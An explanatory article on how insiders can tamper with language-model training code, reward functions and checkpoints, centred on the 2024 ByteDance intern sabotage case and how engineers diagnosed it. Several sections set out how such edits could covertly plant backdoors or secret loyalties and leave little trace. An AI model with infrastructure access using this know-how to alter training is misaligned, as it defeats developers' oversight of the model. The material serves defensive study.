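# Insider tampering with reward code and training infrastructure, including the 2024 ByteDance intern case

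## What can someone with cluster access change in a training run?

A large language model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. The developer sets them by running training code, which feeds the model text and adjusts the weights slightly after each batch to improve the model's predictions. One execution of this code, called a training run, can occupy a cluster of thousands of specialised chips for weeks. Anyone who can alter the training code, the libraries it uses or the files it saves can therefore alter the model without touching the training data.

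Insider tampering means changes of this sort by people with legitimate access to the developer's systems, such as employees, interns or contractors. The best documented case is an intern's interference with model training at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, in 2024. Research on compromised models has mostly studied other kinds of attack. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), a final report on a programme of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, calls poisoned training data the most common method in the literature on attacks. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, also concentrates on data. It leaves bugs planted in training infrastructure out of scope, though it calls such attacks "quite plausible".

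### Who can write to the cluster

Write access is permission to change a file or a running program, not just read it. Developers publish little about who has it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) recommends that companies count the employees and contractors at each tier of access to their in-house models and send the figures to regulators in a confidential annex, because a public account of the defences could help a malicious insider. The paper acknowledges that its advice on insiders goes beyond current practice. The rest of this section therefore describes who can change what under the usual division of labour in such teams, which may differ at any one company.

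Researchers write training code and launch runs. Interns on a research team commonly get similar accounts because they cannot run experiments without them. Infrastructure staff maintain the machines, the storage and the scheduler that assigns jobs to chips, and often hold administrator rights that override ordinary file permissions. Contractors may write training tasks or maintain some component. Automated accounts build software, start jobs and copy files, and some of these now belong to AI models. Delaney and colleagues note that internal models, like the employees who use them, often have access to training infrastructure, weights and proprietary code.

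Seniority is a poor guide to what a person could do. Banerjee and Aarne worry about executives, who can often override security controls, and about junior researchers and engineers, who have direct access to training pipelines and weights and whose actions attract less notice.

### From container image to checkpoint

Pre-training is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of text. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the company Reflection, describes a pre-training run for a model with 501.3 billion weights, using 23.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

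Every machine in the job starts from a container image, which packages the operating system, the libraries and the code. Many of the libraries are widely used. *Agent-R1* (2025), a paper on a reinforcement learning framework, lists DeepSpeed, PyTorch FSDP and Megatron-LM among the standard libraries for spreading training over many chips, and vLLM and SGLang among those for generating text. Infrastructure staff normally maintain the shared image and an automated account builds it, but researchers can often add packages or use their own image instead. A change to one researcher's copy affects that researcher's jobs, while a change to the shared image affects every job that later starts from it, including those of people who don't know what it contains.

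Next, the data loader reads text from storage, shuffles it, cuts it into pieces and sends them to the chips. Researchers usually own this code, and data engineers own the files. A changed loader could skip part of the corpus or repeat part of it without altering the files the data team approved. The filters that clean the corpus beforehand are also code, and Banerjee and Aarne describe an attacker replacing a good filter with a less accurate one.

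The model then predicts each next token, and the loss function combines the errors into a single number. Training adjusts the weights to lower that number. Researchers write the loss function, often in a few lines of code, and changing it changes what the run optimizes for. An added term, for example, would pull the weights towards a second goal alongside the intended one.

From the loss the software computes a gradient for each weight, which measures how much the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. The optimizer turns gradients into changes of the weights. In its simplest form,

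new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient,

where the learning rate is a small number that sets the size of the step. Optimizers in actual use also keep running averages of past gradients, so they carry a memory from step to step. Researchers choose the settings, while the code often sits in a shared library that other people maintain. Too high a learning rate makes the weights swing until the run collapses, and too low a rate wastes weeks of computing. Since the optimizer writes directly to the weights, an altered one could also make changes that have no source in either the data or the loss.

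The work is split across many chips, which each process a share of the batch or hold a slice of the model and exchange results over a fast network many times in every step. Infrastructure staff mainly manage this layer, though a researcher's training job can usually configure it. It is easy to disrupt because the chips wait for each other, so one stalled machine can hold up thousands. A mistake in summing the chips' results would put the same error in every copy of the weights.

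A training run periodically saves a checkpoint to shared storage, containing the weights and usually the optimizer state, so that training can resume after a crash. A complete record of each step would be much larger. Banerjee and Aarne list the weights before and after, the gradients, the optimizer state, the settings, the loss, the random seeds and the batch of data, and expect that keeping all of it would create major storage bottlenecks. Saving checkpoints at intervals is more practical, but whatever happened between two of them is harder to reconstruct.

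The training job's account needs write access to the checkpoint folder, and in many set-ups the rest of the project group and the storage administrators have it too. If someone deletes or damages a checkpoint, the run loses the work since the last good copy. If someone alters one, the resumed run continues from weights that training never produced. Banerjee and Aarne judge crude alterations fairly easy to spot, because zeroed weights are visible in the file and random noise makes the loss jump away from its logged curve. They are more concerned about an attacker who trains a compromised model separately and replaces the real weights with its weights. They recommend signing checkpoints and verifying a hash, a short fingerprint of the file, at each stage.

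### The reinforcement learning loop

Developers then train the model further by reinforcement learning. The model receives a task and writes an answer, perhaps after many steps of searching the web or running code. The record of that attempt is called a rollout. A piece of code called the reward function scores the rollout. An update to the model's weights then makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, the machines that generate answers receive the new weights, and the cycle repeats.

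Reflection ran this loop on about 10,500 chips for four weeks and generated over 100 million rollouts, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*. That is more than 40 a second. People can read samples of the rollouts, but software produces the scores used to train the model.

The software has several parts, and different people look after them. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) divides the loop into four modules: one generates answers, one runs the reward model (a separate model trained to grade answers), one applies rule-based rewards, and one updates the weights. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) adds other sources of reward, including comparison with a known correct answer, the result of running code, and a language model's judgment. In Apple's system, the score can come from a remote server or a simple local computation. This affects who has access, because a local computation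 is part of the code the researcher launches, while a remote server has its own administrators and may score answers for several runs at once.

*Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a design in which a small group of machines stores and updates the weights, a larger group generates the answers, and separate services score them. A gateway sends each answer to a checker chosen by a label on the prompt, so changing the checker, the gateway or the label could change the score. The system gives zero to an answer it cannot score, but retries when the infrastructure is at fault. Tampering that made the system treat infrastructure failures as unscorable answers would penalize the model for correct answers.

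*KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a comparable middle layer, a gateway server that carries all traffic between the generating machines and the environments in which the model acts. A server in that position is a convenient place to keep logs, but one edit to it would also reach every rollout.

Separating the parts of a training system does not necessarily keep ordinary researchers away from reward code. *Relax* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning engine in which the infrastructure moves data and weights, while researchers control reward functions, rollout logic and tools in a separate workspace. Someone with no rights over the infrastructure could therefore still change what the model is rewarded for. The framework used to train the model in *GLM-5* (2026) lets outside programs call the generation servers directly without any change to the optimization code. A reviewer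 who checked only the optimization code would therefore miss changes to the programs that produce the rollouts.

People who write task files, possibly contractors or interns, can also affect training because they help decide how answers are scored. In *MCP-Universe RL* (2026), a task consists of an instruction, a list of tools and the name of the function that scores the answer, and it can also name a container build file with set-up and clean-up steps. The trainer receives the text, the score and a mask marking the tokens to learn from. An error in the mask would make the model learn from the wrong part of a correctly scored rollout.

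### Disruptive and behavioural tampering

Tampering at these points can be disruptive or behavioural. Disruptive tampering is meant to make training fail, slow down or produce a worse model. Behavioural tampering is meant to give the finished model a behaviour its developer did not choose, such as a backdoor that stays hidden until a particular trigger appears in the input.

Banerjee and Aarne similarly distinguish sabotage, which degrades a model's capabilities, from subversion, which makes the model serve the attacker. They classify broad political bias, backdoors, and what they call sophisticated secret loyalties as subversion. A model with a sophisticated secret loyalty schemes for the attacker across many situations without any trigger. They think current models can't scheme this way but may be able to in the near future.

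Their notion of sabotage is narrower than disruption and covers only cases where the finished model performs badly. They consider such sabotage relatively straightforward to detect with benchmarks and performance monitoring. But a run that crashes every night may yield no finished model to benchmark, and researchers expect some crashes anyway.

A fault almost anywhere in the chain will spoil a run, and causing one takes little knowledge of machine learning. To implant a behaviour, a change has to push the weights in a chosen direction, survive later training and leave ordinary performance intact. The loss, reward code, checkpoints and data selection are therefore more likely targets for this than the network layer. Tampering with reward code can serve either aim, since random scoring errors produce a worse model and errors consistently in one direction teach a behaviour.

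### Altering code and poisoning data

Poisoning a dataset requires the least access. Anyone who can publish text on the web can attempt to poison pre-training data, and Banerjee and Aarne cite work by the AI company Anthropic in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of 600 million to 13 billion weights. However, an outsider cannot control whether the text survives filtering or has the desired effect. Post-training data, which includes the examples and human ratings used to refine a model, is mostly private, so poisoning it generally takes an insider, who can also study the filters. Exceptions include users who game the thumbs-up ratings a developer trains on. Altering stored weights or training code requires access to the developer's systems, which an outsider could also get with an engineer's stolen credentials.

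Someone with cluster access can affect much more of a training run by editing code than by poisoning data. A poisoned document influences the model only through its small share of training, and it has to get past the filters first. An edit to the loss affects every example in the run, and an edit to a reward function affects every rollout that function scores.

The edit may also leave no bad data behind. Investigators who suspect data poisoning can search the dataset for the bad examples, though they are hard to find among trillions of tokens. If someone changed the loss instead, the dataset is clean and even a perfect audit of it finds nothing. If someone changed the reward code, the recorded answers are genuine but their scores are wrong. Investigators can detect this only if the developer kept both and rescores the answers with a trusted copy of the function.

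An insider can also restore the original code after the run, while the trained weights keep the effect of the change. The remaining evidence then depends on the developer's records. A version-control system, which stores the history of a codebase, preserves changes made through it. For a file changed directly on the cluster, the developer needs another record, such as a hash of the code and container image that the job loaded.

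Tampering with code has disadvantages for an attacker, however. It requires an account, which may be traced to a person. A change that affects every example is also more likely than 250 documents in a huge corpus to disturb the loss and reward curves that researchers watch. Some malicious code must also remain with the model after training. Reese and colleagues describe backdoors in a model's architecture, for instance in a malicious activation function, one of the small mathematical operations between a network's layers. The model needs that code whenever anyone uses it, so a reviewer can still find the backdoor after release. Loss functions, optimizers and reward functions run only during training and are not part of the released model.

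## What happened at ByteDance in 2024?

In August 2024 ByteDance dismissed an intern, Tian Keyu, for interfering with his colleagues' training runs. Tian, a postgraduate student at Peking University, had worked since 2021 in the company's commercialisation technology team, where his research included image generation. He admits stopping another intern's jobs, but ByteDance and a group of former colleagues accuse him of much more. A Beijing court has ordered him to pay compensation for breach of contract, and ByteDance's appeal was still pending in mid-October 2026.

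The affected projects trained models that generate images and video. Some early coverage described an attack on a large language model, including The Star's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says*, a Reuters story from November 2024. ByteDance had already denied that its large models were involved. Tian is accused of disruptive tampering. None of the accounts below mentions a change to a reward function or claims that Tian tried to give a model a hidden behaviour.

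### The training failures, March to July 2024

The fullest description of the failures comes from a document that former members of the team published in October 2026, more than two years after the events. *田柯宇“投毒”疑云* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), compares the document with ByteDance's notices and Tian's own account. It reports that no court finding on the colleagues' claims was publicly known by 16 October 2026, so the chronology up to 31 July is allegation.

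The colleagues say the first damage was in March 2024, to LlamaGen, an intern-led research project on generating images from text that used no more than 100 GPUs. LlamaGen relied on T5, an existing language model, to turn captions into numbers that the image model could use. According to 凤凰网's *被字节开除的田柯宇称“模型投毒”为朴素的正义 投毒事件受害者发声反驳* (2026), T5's weights were stored in a shared directory, and the colleagues allege that Tian altered them there. Training recovered after the project's author downloaded a fresh copy from the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

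Nobody found the cause at the time. The colleagues later linked the problem to Tian, partly from a record of a code change in ByteDance's internal repository. They attribute the change to him and date it to March 2024. The March starting date is therefore less certain than the events of late July.

In April ByteDance started Goku, a video generation project, two months after OpenAI showed its video model Sora. Goku and the image generation project that Tian worked on had roughly equal numbers of GPUs at first. In June the company began to favour Goku, which also got priority for newly rented chips. The colleagues allege that Goku became Tian's main target between May and July. Goku's training runs failed every day or two at first, and later rarely lasted more than a few hours. During the worst month or two, staff in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle took turns watching the training around the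 clock.

On 30 July a team member found that someone had altered PyTorch, the software library the training code used, inside the container on one machine. The edit affected how the data loader shuffled data, so the parallel processes no longer used the same order. According to login records, only Tian and the machine's owner had used that machine. When the team leader asked him about it, Tian said he had wanted to study the code, and the team did not pursue the matter further that day.

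On 31 July another colleague found scripts in Tian's personal directory that appeared to be meant to damage training. The team compared them with the failures of the previous months, and ByteDance's security staff then questioned him. The company dismissed him in August.

Tian gives a different account of the end of July. In October 2026 he said he had explained everything at a large online meeting in July 2024 and apologised to everyone present.

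### The rumour of 8,000 GPUs

The case became public on 18 October 2024, when messages about it spread through groups on WeChat, China's main messaging service. The ChinaTalk newsletter post *ByteDance Intern Suxtnets 8000 GPUs*, published that month, quotes the claim that malicious code had reached more than 8,000 training chips and that losses might exceed tens of millions of US dollars.

ByteDance replied the next day, confirming that it had dismissed an intern in August for maliciously interfering with a research project's training. It called the figures for chips and losses "seriously exaggerated". The statement, which Futurism quotes in English, denied any effect on commercial projects, online business or the company's large models. *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’* (Rogelberg, 2024), published in Fortune, reports that ByteDance also said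 the intern had never worked at its AI Lab. Rogelberg's headline gives $10 million in damage as a fact, but her article attributes the figure to social media posts.

ByteDance had reason to play down the damage when it responded to the rumour in October 2024, and it gave no figures of its own. Its later lawsuit is more informative because there it had every reason to claim as much as it could support. It sought 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), roughly a ninth of the sum in Rogelberg's headline. TechNode cited legal experts who thought the claim was in line with the company's direct losses, including wasted computing power.

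The colleagues' allegations don't support the figure of 8,000 chips either. The colleagues said LlamaGen used 100 GPUs or fewer. 虎嗅网's *双面田柯宇* (2026), an article hostile to Tian that retells their document at length, puts Goku's cluster at about a hundred machines with several hundred GPUs. That number is less certain because the other reports don't include it, but it is still far below 8,000.

The accounts also differ on how much working time was lost. The colleagues say that researchers and the infrastructure staff who supported them spent months looking for faults. Tian admits that he damaged one intern's experiments and wasted the time of others, but he denies affecting anyone else's research or papers.

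In October 2024 Wu, a technology reporter in Shanghai, relayed an account from the Chinese outlet Jiemian that the intern had exploited a weakness in Hugging Face to put destructive code into the team's shared models, which made training unstable. The same month ChinaTalk pointed to testimony on GitHub from people who described themselves as Tian's former colleagues and accused him of attacking the cluster's code for two months. The allegation that he altered code as well as stopping jobs is therefore as old as the rumour and predates the 2026 dispute by two years, though the same few people may be behind every version of it.

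### The lawsuit and the judgment

On 5 November 2024 ByteDance described the case in an internal disciplinary notice, which gave the intern's surname and dated his conduct to June and July 2024. 凤凰网's *被字节开除的实习生、北大博士田柯宇，在世界模型领域创业* (2026) quotes the main passage, in which ByteDance accused him of writing and altering code to attack a research project's training because he was angry at how the team allocated its resources. The company had also told his university and, as Chen reported in *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million in damages from ex-intern who sabotaged AI project*, two industry associations that deal with employee misconduct.

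The Haidian District People's Court in Beijing accepted ByteDance's civil suit on 25 November. The company sought 8 million yuan for its losses, a public apology, and 20,000 yuan for expenses. Wang and Jin report the last figure in *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m*.

Suing an intern for so much is unusual in China, and ByteDance attributes the lawsuit to Tian's behavior after his dismissal. People inside the company told 凤凰网 that it had at first left the matter to the university, and that Tian then repeatedly denied responsibility, blamed another intern, and reported to the police that others were spreading false stories about him. Tian denies blaming anyone else. He says the company asked him who had written certain posts about the affair, and because he did not know, he checked with the company and then asked the police to find out. A recording or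 minutes of the July meeting would show how much he had admitted by then.

On 4 December, nine days after the court accepted the suit, a paper with Tian as first author won a best paper award at NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference. The paper proposed a new method of image generation and was joint work with the ByteDance team that had dismissed him.

The court of first instance ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan (about $75,000) for breach of contract. It rejected ByteDance's main claim, for 8 million yuan in tort (civil liability for wrongful damage), and its demand for an apology. 凤凰网's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026) reports the ruling and says that ByteDance has appealed.

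It is unclear when the court ruled. 杨 (2026), in *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒*, an article on the Chinese technology site DoNews, places the judgment shortly before the NeurIPS award. That is very unlikely, because the court had accepted the case only nine days earlier.

凤凰网's *字节跳动前实习生田柯宇获近3000万美元融资，创办世界模型公司叫板李飞飞* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg article, states that Bloomberg saw a ruling ordering Tian to pay 500,000 yuan and forfeit all his pay. Tian, however, describes the 500,000 yuan as equal to his pay for three years as an intern plus part of ByteDance's legal costs. If he is right, the forfeited pay may be most of the 500,000 yuan rather than a second penalty.

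The text of the judgment was not public by mid-October 2026, so it is hard to tell how much of ByteDance's account the judges accepted. A tort claim can fail because the judges doubt that the acts took place, because the claimant cannot prove the size of its loss, or because the judges see the dispute as contractual. The finding of breach is as consistent with five stopped jobs as with months of altered code.

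The proceedings are civil. TechNode noted in 2024 that ByteDance might seek criminal charges if it had evidence of deliberate damage, but the later reports mention no criminal charges. In a separate Beijing case, a court sent an engineer to prison for deleting 89 terabytes of a company's AI models and training data, according to OECD's *Engineer Deliberately Deletes 89TB of AI Data, Halting Company Projects* (2026).

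### The interviews and the colleagues' reply, October 2026

On 7 October 2026, Bloomberg reported that a company founded by Tian had raised nearly $30 million at a valuation of $200 million from investors including 5Y Capital and IDG Capital. The company has about ten employees, some from ByteDance, and is developing world models, which simulate how physical scenes change over time. In the Bloomberg interview, Tian admitted that he had shut down another intern's program. He accepted that this was wrong and called it a "vigilante act".

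Outlets that relayed the interview disagree about why he did it. According to the Chinese news sites 凤凰网 and IT之家 (*挑战李飞飞*), he wanted to free computing power for other researchers. The Hong Kong newspaper am730 reported in *字節跳動實習生涉「模型投毒」被炒 創業估值兩億美元* that he thought other people's projects were less valuable than his own and wanted the computing power for himself.

The am730 version is the weaker evidence. It reprints a Taiwanese article that cites a mainland Chinese outlet, which cites Bloomberg, so it is several rewrites removed from the interview. The motive it reports is also close to the one ByteDance alleged in 2024, which someone could have merged with Tian's words while rewriting. The two summaries that cite Bloomberg directly are consistent with each other and with what Tian said in public five days later.

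On 12 October the podcast *elsewhere* released a long interview with Tian. He said a newly arrived intern had taken over other people's computing resources and stopped their programs, choosing colleagues who were unlikely to resist. He said the team had complained to its leader without result, and one colleague had stopped submitting jobs at the end of the day because the intern would close them. Tian was not a target himself, but as the longest-serving intern he felt he had to act. He entered the other intern's programs and froze or stopped them so that the excess chips would go back to everyone else.

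He said he had intervened about five times in about ten days, each time by hand, with a program he had asked GPT to write. He rejected the word "poisoning" and denied that there was any virus. When asked whether this counted as sustained interference, he partly agreed, but said it was nothing like the day-and-night campaign people described. He also conceded that he differed from the intern he was punishing, who had administrator rights and had acted more openly.

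The colleagues published their document shortly after the podcast came out. 凤凰网 counted three people who vouched for it by name, and five in its comparison of the accounts three days later. The site looked up the three on GitHub and found that they had interned at ByteDance and that two shared first authorship of the Goku paper. It concluded that the document was to some extent authentic. The check shows that the signatories were in a position to know what happened, but it doesn't test their claims. They also lost months of work to the failures, and in the document they urge Tian's investors to verify his record before putting in money. Neither Tian nor ByteDance had responded to the new material when 凤凰网 published its article on 13 October.

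### Comparing the accounts

The table marks each claim as admitted by Tian, found by a court, or alleged. Claims he makes in his own defence count as alleged.

| | ByteDance's notices | Tian Keyu's account | Former colleagues' report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | June and July 2024 (alleged) | About ten days, about five interventions (admitted) | March to 30 July 2024 (alleged) |
| Target | One research project of the commercialisation technology team (alleged) | One intern's jobs (admitted); nobody else's experiments (alleged) | Two projects, LlamaGen and Goku (alleged) |
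| Method | Writing and altering code to attack training (alleged) | Stopping or freezing jobs by hand with a program written by GPT (admitted); no "poisoning" (alleged) | Altered libraries, shared weights and checkpoints, and killed processes (alleged) |
| Motive | Anger over the allocation of resources (alleged) | Rough justice against an intern who stopped other people's jobs; no shortage of GPUs (alleged) | A shortage of computing power for his own project (alleged) |
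| Source | Public statement of 19 October 2024; internal notice of 5 November 2024 | Bloomberg interview of 7 October 2026; podcast of 12 October 2026 | Document with named signatories, October 2026, citing code and internal records |
| Court | Breach of contract (found at first instance); tort claim and demand for an apology rejected | He accepts the award | No known finding on its claims |

The accounts of how long the tampering lasted partly overlap. Tian's ten days could fall within the June and July period given in ByteDance's notice, and the 2024 GitHub testimony also described two months of tampering. Only the 2026 document dates the start to March. If the colleagues are right about that, ByteDance's notice left out about three months, possibly because the company listed only what it could prove by November 2024. But the evidence for those earlier months is mainly the LlamaGen episode,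 which the colleagues explained after the fact. Two months is better supported than ten days or five months because ByteDance's notice followed an investigation by its security staff, although ByteDance is also a party to the case.

The dispute over the target may be partly about how to describe the same act. Goku was a team project, so 凤凰网 reasons that interfering with it would affect more than one person. If the intern whose jobs Tian stopped was working on Goku, Tian could see himself as targeting one person even though the whole project lost the run. This would not explain LlamaGen, or an altered library on a machine that other people's jobs depended on.

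The method of tampering matters most because it determines which safeguards could have helped. A stopped job is visible and leaves the model's earlier checkpoints intact, while an altered library or weights file can spoil a run's results without stopping it. The colleagues allege the second kind of tampering in several parts of the training setup, including the data loader, the optimizer and the checkpoints. They also allege that one checkpoint file contained code that gave Tian renewed access to machines.

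ByteDance's November 2024 wording, "writing and altering code", fits the colleagues' claims better than Tian's. Writing a program that stops jobs would not require changing existing code, which "altering" implies he did. But the phrase is short, and the notice does not list the files. The colleagues' strongest evidence would be the login records and the scripts from Tian's directory, if an independent examiner confirmed them.

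Tian's objection to the word "poisoning", which the Chinese press uses for the whole affair, is reasonable because none of the three accounts alleges that he planted bad training data. But it does not address the charge that he changed the code, which would be at least as serious.

The alleged motives fit some of the alleged acts better than others. Stopping a job frees its chips, which would suit an intern who wanted them for his colleagues or for himself. A corrupted run keeps using its chips but produces a worthless model. 虎嗅网 raises this objection to Tian's story that he was helping his colleagues. It also counts against any theory that he was trying to gain chips, though resentment could explain damage that brought him no benefit. LlamaGen is even harder to explain as a fight over computing power, because it was small and the colleagues themselves write that there was not yet any large-scale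 competition for chips in March.

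## Why did it take months to find?

If the colleagues' document is right, engineers in three cities spent months of 2024 looking for faults that a teammate was causing. According to testimony posted on GitHub that October and translated by ChinaTalk, nearly 30 employees lost nearly a quarter's work. But large training runs break constantly for ordinary reasons, and engineers already knew almost every symptom in the document from faulty hardware and buggy code.

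### How often training runs fail for ordinary reasons

Large training runs are interrupted often because one fault can stop the whole run. Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions in 54 days of pre-training on 16,000 GPUs, the chips that do the training. Of these, 419 were unexpected, or about one every three hours, and Meta attributed about 78% of the unexpected ones to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Staff had to intervene significantly only three times, because software handled the rest. ByteDance's paper *MegaScale* (2024), on training with more than 10,000 GPUs, describes a run that restarted over 100 times in several weeks, with software finding and fixing over 90% of the faults.

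Newer figures show that such failures are still routine. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, counted 5,506 cases in which a job hung (stopped making progress without crashing) among 778,135 training jobs over three months. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, report 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers in a recurring Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs. They expect a failure every 18 minutes with 100,000 GPUs.

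The same symptom can come from a broken machine or from a mistake in someone's code. Wan and colleagues examined 26 hangs in jobs with more than 2,000 GPUs and traced 21 to infrastructure and five to code or settings written by the job's users. But user code caused 41 of 62 cases of illegal memory access, a common kind of crash. *L4* (2025), a study of 428 failed training jobs, also finds that hardware is the most common cause, followed by user error. Hardware faults and user errors are hardest to tell apart just after a team starts using a new version of its code.

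Published failure rates vary widely for runs of roughly Goku's size, about a hundred machines with several hundred GPUs. At Meta's 2026 rate, 100 machines would have one interruption every four days. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes hardware problems almost every week on 480 GPUs. According to the survey *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), Meta's training of its OPT model on 992 GPUs was interrupted over 40 times in two weeks, about three times a day. *TrainMover* (2024) cites a similar figure from Meta, an average of 7.9 hours between failures for a job with 1,024 GPUs.

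Goku's early runs allegedly failed once every day or two, which is within the published range and gave little reason for suspicion. Later runs rarely lasted more than two or three hours, about as long as Llama 3 ran between failures on 16,000 GPUs. That was far too short for a project of Goku's size, but it was not evidence of sabotage, because Goku was new and a serious bug or a few bad machines could also have stopped it every few hours.

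### Silent data corruption

A crash usually leaves an error message that helps engineers trace it. But sometimes a chip returns a wrong result without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. Once the wrong number enters the gradients that the chips share, every copy of the model has the error. Wan and colleagues explain that this hides where the error started.

Such errors are rare on any one chip but occur regularly in large training runs. The paper *LLM-PRISM* (2026) reports that Meta attributed six interruptions in Llama 3's training to silent corruption, and that Google estimated one such event every week or two while training its Gemini models. Heavy training workloads can also expose defects in chips that passed the manufacturer's tests.

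Finding the chip responsible can take days. Salpekar and colleagues list 678 unexpected interruptions in Meta's job, of which 37 involved silent corruption or invalid numbers. Engineers traced all 37 to seven machines, in investigations that took from several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights out of two trillion had suddenly jumped by more than ten million. To find faulty machines, Meta now runs the same small training job on many machines with the usual sources of random variation switched off. Healthy machines should then produce identical checkpoints, so a machine whose checkpoint differs is suspect. At ByteDance, Wan and colleagues needed more than eight hours of stress testing to find the machines behind one corruption fault, because they could not reproduce it reliably.

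The Goku team therefore had good reason to suspect hardware when a run went wrong at random, and experience would not have led it to suspect sabotage. Meta's list of causes has no category for deliberate interference, and engineers who did not know that someone had altered a machine's software would probably have recorded its failures as numerical errors or software bugs. Only seven of the 678 interruptions have no known cause, but such a list could still include sabotage recorded as something else.

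### The alleged faults and their symptoms

All the faults in the table are allegations from the colleagues' document, as 凤凰网 and 虎嗅网 retell it. Of these, Tian admits only to stopping or freezing one intern's jobs. The ordinary explanations and tests come from general engineering practice.

| Alleged fault | Visible symptom | Innocent explanation | Test that separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted shared files: altered weights of T5, LlamaGen's caption model | The image model trains without errors but never learns to match pictures to captions | Poor settings, a damaged download, a storage fault, or a research idea that doesn't work | Download the file again from its publisher, repeat the run with the same settings, and compare the old and new files |
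| Changed data sampling | Results differ between runs of the same code; some examples repeat and others never appear | Ordinary random variation, or a bug in the data loader | Record which examples each process receives and compare them with the order the official library produces |
| Reversed or distorted weight updates | The loss jumps suddenly, or the model slowly gets worse | A learning rate that is too high, a bad batch of data, or silent data corruption | Recalculate one update from saved gradients with a trusted copy of the optimizer |
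| Hung communication | The whole job stands still, often until a time limit ends it | A faulty GPU, a network fault or a wrong setting | Find the process that failed to take part, then rerun the job with clean software on that machine |
| Killed jobs | A process disappears and the job stops | Lack of memory, a crash, maintenance, or the scheduler reclaiming the chips | Check the system and scheduler logs for the account or program that ended the process |

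The loss curve and the error messages are not enough to tell these explanations apart, because altered training code can produce the same curve as a bad setting. Most of the tests instead compare the suspect run with something the suspect software did not produce, such as a fresh download or a calculation by a trusted copy of the library. The test for killed jobs relies on logs that whoever stopped the job could not edit.

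The effects of corrupted shared files are especially easy to mistake for a scientific result. The LlamaGen research project tested whether a particular approach to image generation could compete with the dominant one, so if its model learned badly, the obvious conclusion was that the approach or its settings needed work. According to 虎嗅网, the project's author spent weeks adjusting the optimizer and learning rate and checking the storage system.

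The faults would also have been harder to find if several were active in the same weeks, as the colleagues allege of Goku. An engineer might correctly identify and remove one cause, see the next run fail for another reason, and naturally conclude that the first diagnosis was wrong. 凤凰网 describes a similar problem with intermittent faults, where a run that recovers after a change does not prove that the change fixed it.

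### How the team reportedly found the cause

LlamaGen recovered after a fresh download of the T5 weights. Since nothing else in the system had changed, this showed that the old copy was at fault. But damage in storage or during a download would explain the recovery just as well as tampering. Comparing the two files would have shown how they differed, and the storage records might have shown which account last wrote to the old one.

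The Goku investigation progressed when an engineer looked at the installed software instead of the project's own code. According to 虎嗅网, the engineer was checking a machine that had failed repeatedly, opened the container its job ran in, and found that PyTorch's code for shuffling data differed from the official release. The team then checked the login records.

*Ethical Challenges Related to the NeurIPS 2024 Best Paper Award*, an open letter asking the research community to reconsider the prize for Tian's paper, describes the same kind of change. The letter adds that Git, the project's version-control system, did not track files inside the containers, so an engineer who searched the project's history after each failure would have found nothing wrong. 凤凰网 mentions that the same code sometimes worked and sometimes failed, which could have led engineers to the containers earlier. Differences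 in the software installed on two machines can cause this, though so can hardware and random variation.

The login records show who could have changed the library, but not who did. The altered library also explains only part of Goku's trouble. Changed shuffling makes runs impossible to reproduce and may spoil the model, but it would not by itself stop a job or make it hang.

For the other failures, the case against Tian depends mainly on scripts from his directory, which the team matched to problems from the previous months. Hindsight may have influenced this matching, because hangs and sudden jumps in the loss have many causes, but any hang or jump would seem to fit a script designed to cause it. Counting Goku's failures before and after Tian lost access, with the code and machines otherwise unchanged, would be a better test. A sharp fall would support the colleagues' account, although repairs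 made in the same week could also explain it.

### Five failures on one machine

虎嗅网 describes the kind of pattern the engineers faced, in which 99 machines ran normally and the numbers on one suddenly blew up. Suppose that a job runs on 100 machines and fails five times, and that every failure starts on the same machine. If failures fall evenly and independently, the first can start anywhere, and each of the other four then has a 1 in 100 chance of starting on the same machine. The chance that all four do is

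(1/100) × (1/100) × (1/100) × (1/100) = 1 in 100 million.

This figure assumes that the job failed only five times. If it failed 20 times and an engineer noticed that five of the failures began on one machine, the chance that some machine has at least five is much higher, about 1 in 7,000, because there are many ways to pick five failures out of 20. That is still small enough to reject the idea that every machine is equally likely to fail.

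The calculation shows only that the cause is probably local to the machine, and that cause could be broken hardware rather than tampering. Meta's 37 numerical failures came from seven machines in a job that ran on thousands, and the paper does not suggest that anyone had interfered with those seven.

Engineers often treat a fault that stays on one machine as a hardware fault. *MegaScale* reports that ByteDance's engineers saw certain machines take about 10% longer than others to do the same calculations in several different experiments. They concluded that the fault was in the machines rather than the software. This reasoning works only if every machine runs the same software, because if someone alters the library on one machine, the resulting fault will also stay on that machine.

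Investigators can separate the two explanations by running the job in a clean container on the same machine. The container image has to come from a trusted copy, and the job must not load libraries or scripts from shared folders that someone may have changed. If the failures continue, the cause is probably the hardware or the software beneath the container, such as the chip's driver. If they stop, the cause was probably inside the old container. Investigators can also move the old container to a healthy machine, where a fault inside the container should reappear. Neither test shows intent, since a colleague may have made an honest mistake while patching a library. To judge intent, investigators need to see what the change does and who made it.

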